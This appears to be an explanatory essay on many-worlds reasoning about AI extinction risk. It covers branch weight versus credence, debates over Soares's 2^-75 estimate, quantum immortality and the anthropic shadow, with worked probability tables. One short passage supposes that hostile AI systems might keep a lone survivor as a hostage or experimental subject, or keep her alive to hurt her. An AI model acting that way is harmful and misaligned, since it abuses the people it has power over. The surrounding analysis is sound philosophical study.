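"Humanity survives in some branch", "humanity survives in most branches" and "humanity will probably survive" are different claims. The first requires the surviving branches to have a total weight above zero, and the second requires a weight above one half. The third depends on the average of that weight over hypotheses, with each hypothesis counted according to its probability. Two more imaginary people, Cleo and Dan, show that the second claim can be likely when the third is false, and unlikely when the third is true. Cleo gives 60% to a weight of 0.6 and 40% to a weight of almost zero, so she gives 60% to survival in most branches, but her probability of survival is about 36%. Dan gives 40% to a weight of almost one and 60% to a weight of 0.4, so he gives only 40% to survival in most branches, but his probability of survival is about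 64%.

| Person | Credence that some branch survives | Credence that most branches survive | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Ben | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Cleo | 100% | 60% | 36% |
| Dan | 100% | 40% | 64% |

Cleo thinks that humanity probably survives in most branches, and also that it will probably die. These beliefs are consistent because humanity survives in only slightly more than half of the branches in her good case, and in very few in her bad case. Dan thinks that humanity probably dies in most branches, but he still expects it to survive. All four agree that humanity survives in some branch, so we can't judge from that how worried any of them should be.

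### How quantum events become large ones

How much the outcome varies between branches depends partly on how much quantum events can affect something as large as the fate of a civilisation. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that quantum events are the source of all the randomness that people successfully describe with probabilities.

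Their argument begins with colliding balls. Quantum mechanics does not allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact sideways speed, so there is always some uncertainty, Δb, in how far off-centre two balls meet. For billiard balls the smallest possible Δb is about 5 × 10^-17 metres, roughly a thirtieth of the width of a proton. A ball that leaves a collision at a slightly different angle drifts further off course as it travels, so each collision magnifies the uncertainty. If the balls have radius r and travel a distance l between collisions, the uncertainty after n collisions is:

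Δb × (1 + 2l/r)^n

A billiard ball has a radius of 2.9 centimetres. If it travels a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70. After eight collisions the uncertainty is as large as the ball, and which ball it hits next depends on quantum chance. On Everett's view, different branches then contain different collisions.

| System | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
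|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 25 |
| Billiards | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | fewer than 1 |
| Air | fewer than 1 |

The billiards figure is for an idealised game, since on a real table friction may stop the balls first. The results for air and water matter more. Their molecules are so light and small that the uncertainty before the first collision is nearly half a molecule's radius in water and about 18 times the radius in air. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all the randomness in these fluids is quantum in origin.

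They then apply this to a coin toss. The nerve signals that tell the hand to flip and catch the coin vary in timing by about a millisecond. One explanation is that water molecules jostle the proteins in nerve cells, changing how many channels are open at a given moment. If the hand moves at 5 metres a second, the flip adds another 5, and the coin is one centimetre wide, the timing error changes the number of turns by about half a turn, which is enough to change heads to tails.

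Albrecht and Phillips admit they have left out significant factors, and their numbers favour their conclusion. With those numbers, the coin turns more than 600 times a second. At 40 turns a second, which is closer to an ordinary toss, the same timing error changes the result by only about 0.03 of a turn. Variation in how hard the person flips could still make the toss unpredictable, but the calculation does not include it.

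The physicist Sean Carroll proposed a counterexample to Albrecht and Phillips's general claim. A person can bet sensibly on the millionth digit of pi without knowing what it is, although no quantum event affects the digit. Albrecht and Phillips answer that the bet is fair only because nobody chose that position with the value of the digit in mind. The position is picked using a brain, a roulette wheel or something similar, and quantum noise in that process keeps the choice unrelated to the digit. This may explain why a long series of such bets comes out even, but the millionth digit is still the same in every branch.

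Albrecht and Phillips's claim is also limited to the probability of an observation if a theory is true. They expressly leave out a scientist's confidence in the theory itself, which they call a personal choice. In the averaging formula, their argument applies to the weights, w1 and w2, but not to the credences P(H1) and P(H2), which cover questions such as whether alignment is easy. Even if every coin toss is a quantum event, a person's 10% chance of survival can still mostly reflect ignorance about such questions.

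### Why the starting date matters

Two branches that split a second ago differ in the positions of some molecules. Over time those differences change the weather, then who meets whom, and then which children are born. Soares is fairly confident that quantum events can change who is born, so that someone who goes back 50 years can "reroll the population dice". He also wonders how many lucky events it would take, starting in the 1880s, to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science.

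A claim about the share of surviving branches therefore needs a starting date. Suppose we count from 1976, and by 2026 branches with 20% of the weight contain careful civilisations, which survive 90% of the time, while the other 80% contain careless ones, which survive 1% of the time. Counting from 1976, humanity survives in 18.8% of branches by weight (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01). But people living in a careless branch in 2026 have only a 1% chance of survival. On Everett's view the careful civilisations are real, but those people can no longer join one. The critic on LessWrong had the same point in mind when admitting that people very like us may thrive in branches that split from ours centuries ago. That possibility did little to reduce the critic's sadness about what may happen here.

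Soares thinks the chances get worse as the starting date gets later. He sees practically no hope for people who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching. Humanity passes a point of no return some time before that. He doesn't know whether it comes weeks, months or years before the end, but he doubts that it comes decades before, because over decades chance can change who makes up much of the population. But he also doubts that, if our civilisation fails at alignment, humanity survives in even 1% of the branches that have split over the last 12,000 years, because he thinks the causes of the failure have been present through much of recorded history.

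### Soares's 2^-75

Soares's most extreme claim is about a population that comes nowhere near solving alignment. He guesses that the branches in which those same people survive have far less than 2^-75 of the weight. 2^-75 is the chance that 75 fair coins all land heads, about 1 in 38 sextillion (38 followed by 21 zeros).

The exponent comes from a calculation about compensating AIs in other branches, and Soares did not offer it as an estimate of the weight. His reasoning about the weight can be expressed in bits, where each bit is the result of a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes. Choosing n of these results picks out 2^-n of the weight. If 20 well-chosen results were enough to save humanity, the surviving branches would have a weight of at least 2^-20, or about one in a million. Soares guesses that a population nowhere near a solution needs more than 75. He suggests that the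 number needed is roughly the number of bits it would take to specify an AI with the right goals, given what the people already know, so if they know very little, luck has to supply nearly the whole design.

He denies that this makes success rare among all possible human populations. The claim is about one failing population and depends on a strict idea of who counts as the same people. He recalls a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it.

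Nor does the claim mean that humanity's probability of survival is 2^-75, because our own population may not be a failing one.

Matolcsi found the figure hard to believe even for a failing population, because the world seems too chaotic. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might stop the production of advanced chips, and meanwhile the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for "designer babies" and legalise experiments that turn out to work. Neither event requires an AI's goals to come out right by luck. This is a serious problem for Soares's rough rule, because stopping or delaying a dangerous machine takes far less information than designing a safe one.

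### What a year of safety work would be worth

Matolcsi also asked Soares why he works on AI safety if the outcome is so firmly settled. Soares replied by asking whether Matolcsi would give up in a fully deterministic universe just because the outcome was fixed, though unknown. This is a good reply to fatalism. An engineer's work can be the reason a bridge stands even if she was always going to do it, because the bridge would have fallen without it.

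Matolcsi's answer was that people's work does vary between branches, and he used this variation to put a limit on its value:

1. Each year, bad luck takes some important people away from their work. Matolcsi thinks the chance that a person as important as Soares dies, falls badly ill or has their career ruined is hardly less than 0.1% a year, and smaller illnesses cost people weeks or months.
2. Suppose we rank the branches one year from now by how lucky they are. Matolcsi estimates that the branch at the 90th percentile contains about 0.01 years more of work like Soares's than the branch at the 50th.
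3. If the total weight of survival is below 2^-75, the chance of survival in the 90th-percentile branch can't be much above 2^-72. A tenth of the branches are at least that lucky, so a higher chance there would push the total above 2^-75.
4. The extra 0.01 years of work therefore raises the chance of survival by no more than about 2^-72. Matolcsi concludes that a full year of Soares's work raises it by at most 2^-62.

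His limit is generous, since 100 times 2^-72 is only about 2^-65. Even at 2^-62, a year of work would save about two billionths of a life on average, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now. Someone who spends their life buying bed nets against malaria would save far more. Matolcsi grants that the work might still be worth doing because so many future people are at stake. If the weight were 2^-100, he thinks Soares should work on malaria instead.

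Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a second version of the argument in the same discussion. He supposes that Soares is 35 and that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. Soares's birth depended on a little quantum luck 35 years ago, and similar luck could have produced someone else equally useful. One bit of luck can therefore reduce the risk by at least one in 10 billion, which is nearly 4 trillion times 2^-75.

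For branches that split only ten years ago, Greenblatt supposes that ten bits of luck spare Soares an illness and give him one more week of work. Spread over a 20-year career, that week reduces the risk by about one in 10 trillion. Branches with that luck have about a thousandth of the weight, so the extra survivors have a weight of roughly 2^-53, still several million times 2^-75.

Greenblatt called his argument "a bit messy", because the one in 10 billion is an average over hypotheses, whereas Soares's claim is about the weight on one of them. The averaging formula shows why this matters. Here are invented figures for someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed:

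| Hypothesis | Credence | Weight of surviving branches | Increase from a year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 10% | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| The outcome is in the balance | 10% | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Humanity is doomed | 80% | below 2^-75 | almost 0 |

This person's probability of survival is 15%. A year of their work raises it by one in 10 million, which is worth about 800 present lives on average. Nearly all of that value comes from the second row, so the tiny weight in the third row gives them no reason to change careers.

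Soares eventually answered along these lines, agreeing that the weight of survival, starting from now, is far above 2^-75 in some of the possible worlds he considers plausible. He wrote that his choices are meaningful because of the worlds in which they affect the chance of survival, even if he thinks those worlds are not the most likely ones. The objection therefore works only against someone who is almost certain that the outcome is settled to within 2^-75, one way or the other. Soares had come close to this position when he called the outcome "probably physically overdetermined", but "probably" allows for the second row.

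Another commenter, RussellThor, put survival at only about 95% even if alignment is easy, because people might still destroy themselves with weaker AI systems. A third, mattmacdermott, compared safety work to voting, which people may have reason to do even when no single vote changes the result.

Soares's best guess was still that a doomed humanity would need more than 75 lucky results, starting from now, to be saved. He had not thought about it in detail and said that argument could change his mind. Matolcsi's example of an attack on Taiwan might be such an argument. If the attack happens in 0.1% of branches, and the delay it causes then saves humanity one time in a thousand, the surviving branches have a weight of about one in a million, which takes about 20 bits of luck. But this holds only if the 0.1% is a branch weight. If it is only somebody's credence, the plans and personalities of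 the leaders involved may already have ruled the attack out in nearly every branch, or made it almost certain.

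## When conditioning on survival is coherent

An attack on Taiwan that stopped chip production would delay powerful AI, so it should be more common among surviving worlds than among doomed ones. Suppose someone gives an attack a 10% chance, and thinks humanity survives in 30% of the possible worlds with an attack and 10% of those without one. Out of 1,000 worlds, that gives:

| | Humanity survives | AI destroys humanity | Total |
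|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Taiwan | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No attack | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

An attack happens in 25% of the surviving worlds (30/120), compared with 10% of all worlds. The 25% is the relevant figure for working out how humanity will have survived, if it does. This is ordinary conditional probability, and it makes sense as long as the probability of survival is above zero. Conditioning on survival doesn't change that probability, which is still 12%.

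People can also update on the fact that they are alive now, which they know and do not merely suppose. Say a man eats a mushroom he can't identify. He thinks there is a 20% chance that it belongs to a species that kills nine eaters in ten within a week. A week later he is alive. Out of 100 such cases, 80 involve a harmless mushroom and 2 a poisonous one that failed to kill, so his credence that it was poisonous should fall to 2/82, or about 2%. His survival is evidence like any other. (Estimates based on a whole species' long survival raise further problems, because of observation selection effects.)

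On the first day, his chance of living through the week is 82%, and nothing has happened yet to change it. Suppose he now reasons differently and concludes that he is sure to survive, because he will never experience being dead and so will find himself alive whenever he checks. His premise doesn't support that conclusion, since it would be just as true if the mushroom killed all but one in a million of the people who ate it.

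The same situation arises without the danger when a university writes only to the applicants it admits. An applicant knows in advance that any letter she gets will be good news, but this gives her no evidence about whether one will come. People should update on the evidence they have, so she shouldn't reason as if she had been admitted until a letter arrives.

A consistent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This rule is easy to misapply. The mushroom eater will be certain that he survived in every future in which he holds any credence, but he mistakenly averages over those futures alone and leaves out the 18% in which he is dead.

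### Quantum immortality

The many-worlds interpretation gives this reasoning its strongest form. The physicist Euan Squires described a quantum version of Russian roulette, in which a device either kills the player instantly or leaves her unharmed, depending on the result of a quantum measurement. In a universe with single outcomes, there may be nobody left afterwards. If many worlds is true, there is always a branch in which the player is alive and remembers sitting down to play, and none in which she experiences being dead. After ten rounds at even odds, the branches with a living player have only 1/1,024 of the weight.

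People who believe in quantum immortality conclude that she should expect to find herself alive, no matter how long she plays. They often extend this to illness and accidents, since almost any danger leaves a tiny quantum chance of escape. It is as if the applicant knew that some version of her would get a letter.

David Lewis, the philosopher who held that possible worlds literally exist, took this argument seriously in his lecture "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", published posthumously in 2004. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post about the lecture, quotes his main premise: "The experience of being dead should never be expected to any degree at all". On this premise, the cat should ignore the branches in which it dies and divide its expectations among the rest.

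Lewis had thought this since about 1960. *David Lewis and Science Fiction* quotes a 2001 letter in which he wrote, "One surviving branch is good enough. Who needs two?" He got the idea from a magazine story about a company that claimed to transmit its customers to their destinations but really copied them and killed the originals. In a draft of the lecture he said that this wasn't very nefarious, provided the killing caused no unpleasantness, and that if it were reliable, he would prefer it to a 17-hour flight to Melbourne.

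Lewis did not accept the many-worlds interpretation. In the lecture he tells anyone willing to run a risk for the truth to wander on a busy road soon after closing time. He says that people who find themselves alive will have excellent evidence for many worlds, and can repeat the test if they still have doubts.

He also warned that the argument implies continued experience, not good health. Suppose a lorry hits a pedestrian and kills her in 990 branches out of 1,000 by weight, leaves her badly injured in 9 and misses anything vital in 1. If she ignores the branches in which she dies, she should assign a 90% probability to being badly injured. She then meets the next danger in that condition, while her friends, whose deaths she can observe, die at the usual rate. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) summarises Lewis as thinking that the immortal would end up crippled, lonely,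 mentally infirm and deathly ill without ever dying.

*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* treats this as a question of which future people count as the original person. Its solution draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory that a person continues as whichever successor most closely continues them. On such a theory, a badly injured successor with no memories might not be the pedestrian.

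Dying also usually takes time. As *Expecting Immortality* points out, someone who lives long enough to see the bullet coming seems to have a future in which she sees it and then experiences nothing more. If she should expect that future to some degree, she should also expect to die to some degree. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped popularize the roulette example, has made a similar point about ordinary deaths, in which consciousness usually fades instead of stopping at once.

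### Papineau's reply

Another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, used the same reasoning in 2000 as an objection to many worlds. He imagined someone inviting you to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, with a 50% chance that poison fumes kill you both. If you refuse, you risk an unpleasant but not life-threatening punishment. He argued that under many worlds you should get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed.

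The philosopher David Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, answers that this follows only if you weigh only the outcomes that some successor of yours survives to experience. You could instead weigh every outcome, including those in which you die. Suppose coming out unharmed is worth 100, refusing is worth 80 and death is worth 0. If you leave death out, getting in is worth 100, so you should do it. If you include death, getting in is worth 50, the average of 100 and 0, so you should refuse, as you would if only one outcome occurred.

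Papineau finds no good reason to leave death out. One possible reason is that only experiences have value, so a future without any counts for nothing. He replies that a person can sensibly care whether their secret garden flourishes after they die, even if nobody will ever see it. And a future that lacks good experiences is still worse than one that has them. The argument would also apply equally well without many worlds, and nobody thinks that people in a single universe should be indifferent to death.

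His other main objection is to a step he calls "premature renormalization", in which Peter Lewis scales up the probabilities of the outcomes you survive until they add to 1. A survivor who climbs out of the box is entitled to do this because she is now in a branch where the atom did not decay, but you are not entitled to do it before you get in, when the branches in which you die have half the weight of your future branches. The mushroom eater made the same mistake by assuming on the first day a certainty that he would be entitled to only at the end of the week.

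Papineau does describe one version of the theory in which the danger would disappear. Some physicists and philosophers have suggested that the future divides into branches only where there are minds to experience them. If so, every branch contains minds, and there may be no branch in which you are dead, although other people's experience of seeing you die could still produce one. Papineau remarks that such a theory wouldn't be very reassuring if it implied that getting into the box was dangerous but that actions that would probably destroy all sentient life were not. Most supporters of many worlds avoid this result because they think decoherence produces the branches whether or not anyone is there.

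David Lewis saw the conclusion that we should always expect to survive as a reason to wish many worlds false, but not as a reason to believe it false. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, replied that many worlds contains a coherent account of probability, and a better one than orthodox metaphysics offers. Papineau saw no good reason to abandon the rule that expectations should follow branch weight just because some branches contain a death.

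### Two meanings of "what should I expect?"

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophical defence of the idea, distinguishes two questions. The first is what will happen, including whether someone will survive, and the answer depends on branch weight. The second is which future a person should expect to find herself in. This concerns only futures that contain her, just as someone who asks what sort of home she could give a child, if she had one, ignores futures in which she has no child.

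Both questions are sensible, but the one about where she will find herself is conditional on her survival, like asking how common an attack on Taiwan is among surviving worlds. The roulette player can use it to work out what she will see if she lives. She is alive in 100% of the futures in which she is alive, but that is trivially true and gives her no reason to raise her credence that she will live. *The Costs* accepts that there is no conflict with the usual rule for quantum probabilities.

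The remaining disagreement is about values. *The Costs* argues that nothing in physics or logic shows that a person's purely selfish interests must extend to branches she is missing from. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks that the prospect of oblivion is bad in itself and that the survivors don't make up for it. If one version of you loses a dollar and another wins a million, the loser is no better off, because after the split they are different people. The philosopher David Wallace, who has given a detailed proof that rational agents should follow branch weight, concedes that he has no conclusive argument on this point. *The Costs* explains that his proof can't provide one because it shows how to rank a given set of outcomes, while the dispute is over whether oblivion belongs in the set.

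*The Costs* tries to make indifference more attractive by describing a future in which nearly all energy comes from a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists then discover that the reactors should be setting off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything without warning. By their calculations everybody should die within five minutes, but the reactors have been running for more than twenty years. Scientists eventually agree that many worlds is true and that people survive only in the rare branches that were spared. Stopping the reactors would cause famine and war, so nobody acts, and those who still worry come to be seen as fanatics.

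The story may well be right about how people would feel. But it follows only the survivors, and *The Costs* acknowledges that most of the successors of anyone in it are dead and so have no attitudes. People in that world could also explain their survival in a more ordinary way, by concluding that the physics is wrong. A theory that gives twenty years of survival a probability of almost zero should lose nearly all its credibility when people survive that long. The scientists avoid this conclusion only by holding that survival in some branch was certain all along.

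Papineau rejects this use of past survival too. Suppose someone gives many worlds a 50% chance and survives a game that she had a 1 in 128 chance of surviving. If she learns only that a survivor exists, her credence in many worlds should rise to over 99%, because a survivor was certain on many worlds and had a 1 in 128 chance otherwise. But Papineau says she has learned something more specific, that she is the survivor, and this was no more likely on many worlds than on its rivals, so her credence should stay at 50%.

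*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that, if the branches contain just one survivor, "I am the survivor" adds nothing to "there is a survivor" unless some hidden fact about identity makes her one person rather than another. Carroll and Wallace, its main targets, don't believe in such facts. The paper also compares Papineau's argument with one by the philosopher Roger White, who argued that many universes can't explain why ours permits life, since the others do nothing to make ours hospitable. Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for the explanation that White rejects.

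This is a real difficulty for anyone who relies on the word "I", but less of one for someone who relies on branch weight. The survivor's branch has 1/128 of the weight whoever she is, and that figure follows from many worlds itself.

### A digit of pi and seven coins

James Miller suggested, and Alexey Turchin developed, a puzzle whose answer depends on whether one conditions on "I survived" or on "someone survived in some branch". Both men take quantum immortality seriously. In the puzzle, a person guesses the tenth digit of pi before going to sleep. During the night, a machine flips seven quantum coins and kills her in her sleep unless her guess was right or all seven coins land heads.

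Her guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. Out of 1,280 equally likely cases:

| | Seven heads | Any other result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess is right | 1 | 127 | 128 |
| Guess is wrong | 9 | 1,143 | 1,152 |
| Total | 10 | 1,270 | 1,280 |

She dies in the 1,143 cases in which her guess is wrong and the coins don't save her, and survives in the other 137. Her guess is right in 128 of those 137 cases, so if she wakes up, the probability that she guessed correctly is 128/137, or about 93%.

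Miller and Turchin then suppose that she is convinced of quantum immortality. She is sure that she will wake up, and she knows that when she does, she should be 93% confident in her guess. It seems to follow that she should already be 93% confident before she goes to sleep. They find this nonsensical, because going to bed under threat of death can't provide evidence about a digit of pi.

The two halves of this reasoning use different numbers for the same thing. The 93% depends on giving someone with a wrong guess a 1 in 128 chance of waking. A believer in quantum immortality gives her a chance of 1, because there is always a branch in which the coins land heads. With that figure, waking up carries no news about the digit:

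P(right given waking) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

Someone who believes in quantum immortality stays 10% confident in her guess about pi, and expects with about 90% probability to wake up and see seven heads. Miller and Turchin give this calculation as a counterargument. Someone who doesn't believe in quantum immortality is 10% confident in the guess at night and 93% confident after waking in the morning. Neither person can predict pi, and the paradox appears only when somebody combines the believer's certainty of waking with the unbeliever's 93%.

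The unbeliever makes better bets in the morning. Suppose that 1,280 people go through this with different unknown digits. On average, 137 wake up, of whom 128 guessed correctly. If they all still gave their guesses a 10% chance of being right, they would accept even odds that they were wrong, and 128 would lose while 9 won. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the same proportions hold when branches are counted by weight.

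Miller and Turchin offer three ways out:

1. Give up on estimating probabilities in such cases, or ignore quantum immortality.
2. Accept that quantum immortality lets a person predict a digit of pi.
3. Accept a "future anthropic shadow", in which events that will help a person survive become more likely to show up now.

Someone who ignores quantum immortality can still use probabilities, since the table gives one for the night and another for the morning. Looking up the digits at bedtime would test the idea that the sleeper can predict pi. About 128 of the 1,280 guesses would be right, no matter how firmly the guessers believed they would wake.

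Turchin is most interested in the future anthropic shadow. It is supposed to work only for events that chance can still change, so it would affect the coins but not the digit. His example for AI is a rising risk of war over Taiwan, which he suggests people may be observing because a war would help them survive. He admits that he hasn't shown how a future survivor's weight could move back into the present. He also mentions that Nvidia was expected to produce 3 million of its H100 AI chips in 2024, which doesn't suggest a shortage. The Taiwan table shows how someone could come to suspect such an effect even without a shadow. An attack is two and a half times as common among surviving worlds as among worlds in general, but people today don't know that they live in a surviving world, so their credence in an attack should be 10%.

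### Are the pessimists wrong, or does humanity get lucky?

Miller and Turchin built the puzzle as a model of AI risk. A person who expects AI to kill everyone thinks there is a 10% chance the pessimists are wrong about the danger and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity gets extremely lucky. Quantum luck can't affect whether the pessimists are wrong. By the same arithmetic as in the puzzle, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving, and if it does survive, there is a 93% chance that the pessimists were wrong.

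Pessimists can accept this without changing their view. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the danger is real and gives humanity 1 chance in 10,000 of escaping by luck if it is. On these figures too, if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance that the danger was never real. Pessimists can therefore expect to die and still agree that any survivors would probably look back on them as foolish.

The conditional figure does matter for choices that bring benefits only if people survive. Miller and Turchin's example is a long-term investor. If the pessimists are right about how powerful AI will become, and humanity survives by luck, shares in a company with a large stake in AI, such as Microsoft, should do very well. If the pessimists are wrong because AI stalls in several important areas, they should do less well. The investor can use the money only if she survives, and given survival, there is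 a 93% chance that the pessimists were wrong, so she should plan mostly for that world. A believer in quantum immortality who keeps that probability at 10% would plan mostly for the lucky world. The ordinary investor can choose her shares this way and still think that she probably won't survive to collect the returns.

Turchin mentions a difference between the two cases. Somewhere in a large enough universe, someone just like the sleeper faces a different digit and guesses correctly, whereas if alignment is hard, it is hard for every civilisation. A world where alignment is easy would also have a different history, and its AI research might already look different. People can update on that kind of evidence now, without assuming anything about whether they will survive.

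### The many-worlds reply to "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death With Dignity", about people who live inside their awful reality, proposes that humanity, having almost no chance of survival, should at least try to raise its log odds. One LessWrong commenter thought that this contradicted Yudkowsky's views on physics. The commenter reasoned that if every outcome with a non-zero chance happens in some branch, then things go well somewhere and the survivors will be fine, and asked why we should worry about the branches in which everyone dies.

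A critic answered that this would be an argument against ever caring about one's own death. Anyone who accepted it should agree to play Russian roulette for a dollar with five of the six chambers loaded, because only the branches in which the gun didn't fire would count. The critic thought that caring whether one dies could not possibly be unreasonable. Many worlds doesn't imply that it is, because a person can care about all their future branches in proportion to their weight, which makes roulette as bad an idea as it would be in a single world. If many worlds did imply it, that would be a reason to doubt many worlds or to rethink one's preferences from the beginning.

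Neither this nor Wallace's proof refutes someone who sincerely doesn't care about the branches they are missing from, but this does show what else that person has to accept. The commenter's argument uses no special fact about AI, so anyone who finds it comforting about AI but not about revolvers is applying it inconsistently.

The critic also pointed out that some players survive the gunshot with terrible brain damage, and that humanity might likewise survive a hostile AI but live in misery. Such outcomes are unlikely overall, but they may not be a small share of the branches with survivors, so Lewis's warning applies to a whole species as well as to individuals.

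Others in the discussion doubted that many worlds would change what anybody should do. One argued that in most surviving branches, slightly luckier versions of the same people still had to solve alignment by hard work, so hoping for those branches means hoping that the work gets done. The same commenter thought the argument might comfort people about the experiences they hope to have, but not about the state of the world. A mother, for example, wants her children to be safe even in the branches where she won't be there to see it.

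Another LessWrong user argued that many worlds would give hope to anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, since the theory is more likely to be true than humanity is to survive by his estimate. Someone replied that in most situations a person lives in both branches or dies in both. The LessWrong dispute over the computer that gives 62 was about the same point.

### One person's survival and humanity's

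Even if quantum immortality were true, it would guarantee survival only for the person doing the reasoning. On this argument, she should ignore branches where she is dead because she has no successor in them, but that reason doesn't apply to a branch where she is alive and everybody else is dead. Turchin has listed ways this could happen with AI. The machines might fail to find her, keep her as a hostage or an experimental subject, or keep her alive to hurt her.

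Ben gave alignment a 10% chance of being easy and a 90% chance of being so hard that humanity survives in only 1 branch in 10,000 by weight. He can work out what he would be promised. Suppose that, if alignment is very hard, the AI kills almost everyone but happens to leave Ben alive in another 9 branches in 10,000.

If Ben treats his survival in the ordinary way, these strange branches hardly matter. Given that he lives, there is a 99% chance that humanity does too, because nearly all the probability of his survival comes from the case in which alignment is easy. But if he is certain to survive whichever hypothesis is true, his survival is no evidence that alignment is easy, and he has to stay 90% confident that it is very hard. If it is very hard, almost everyone else is dead in nine tenths of the branches in which he survives. He should therefore expect an 81% chance of ending up in such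 a branch, and only a 19% chance of living alongside the rest of humanity.

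## Does our existence hide past danger?

Someone who eats a mushroom and is still alive a week later has good evidence that it was harmless. Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years, which seems to be even better evidence that events capable of ending it are rare. Some researchers think this inference is flawed, because nobody can find such an event in their own planet's past, however common these events are.

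In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for past catastrophes that we could not have observed because they would have prevented our existence. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars from how often they have happened. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this method systematically understates the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers.

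### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković (2007) had already quantified the effect in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. He considers a past period in which a catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. If no catastrophe happens, humanity is certain to survive. His example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which on one speculative hypothesis reduced the human population to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. He sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1.

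Out of 100 possible worlds, 50 have no eruption, and humanity survives in all of them. The other 50 have an eruption, and humanity survives in 5. Observers therefore exist in 55 worlds, and in only 5 of those, or 1 in 11, can they find an eruption in their past. In general:

P(eruption given survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption, 1/2, is 5.5 times the 1/11 that survivors find. This factor grows as the eruptions become deadlier:

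| Chance of surviving an eruption (Q) | Share of surviving worlds with an eruption | True chance (0.5) divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5 |

If nobody can survive an eruption, no surviving world contains one, and the factor is infinite. Ćirković concludes that we can't use the past to predict such events.

Other researchers have used the same idea. In *Nature* in 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that if intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise, we can't even use Earth's survival to rule out with 99% confidence that something sterilises the average cosmic neighbourhood every 1,000 years. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated how often natural causes would drive humans extinct. They worried that if human evolution required 10 million years without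 an asteroid impact, any humans would find such a gap in their past, whatever the true rate of impacts.

### Two effects that cancel

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that none of this should change anyone's estimate of the risk. He makes three claims:

1. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
2. Given that life has survived, the observed frequency of these events is evidence that the true rate is higher than that frequency.
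3. The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a true rate close to the observed one.

He imagines a series of generations on Earth, with some chance of a supervolcanic eruption before each. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows how likely life is to survive an eruption but not how likely eruptions are, so he counts the ones in the geological record.

Suppose the record covers 11 generations and contains one eruption, which life had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. Jack considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per generation or that it is 1/11. He imagines a million possible worlds of each kind, all equally likely.

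| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life survives all 11 generations | 1,393 | 391,035 |
| Life survives and there was exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,554 |

Survival alone favours the lower chance by about 281 to 1, which is the effect in claim 1. Exactly one eruption happened in 39% of surviving worlds with the higher chance and 10% of those with the lower, so the count favours the higher chance by 3.9 to 1, as stated in claim 2. Together, these give odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance.

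Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got heads once would reach the same 72 to 1 in favour of a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair one. The deadliness of the eruptions makes no difference, and the formula for the probability of the record shows why. If there were k eruptions in n generations, each with probability p, and life survived each one with probability q, then:

P(record) = (number of possible orders) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

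The last term, q^k, is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect how the values compare. The record is most likely when p is k/n, the observed frequency. Jack's confidence in this estimate grows with the length of the record. If he had found 10 eruptions in 110 generations, the odds against a chance of 1/2 would be more than a billion billion to one.

### The net, the dog and the Martian

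Thomas thinks a misleading comparison with fishing makes the shadow seem plausible. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing from this about the number of small fish, since she could not have caught any. Jack likewise seems to learn nothing from the absence of fatal eruptions in his past.

But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this particular pond. The large holes are then strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. She still could not have caught a small fish, so that can't be what made her catch uninformative in the original case. The two cases differ in what she can infer about the pond from the size of the holes. Jack's case resembles this second one, because he can infer something about eruptions from the fact that humanity reached his generation.

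Survivorship bias works in a similar way. If David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns little about the diet from their long lives, since he could probably have found ten even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, he would have good evidence for it.

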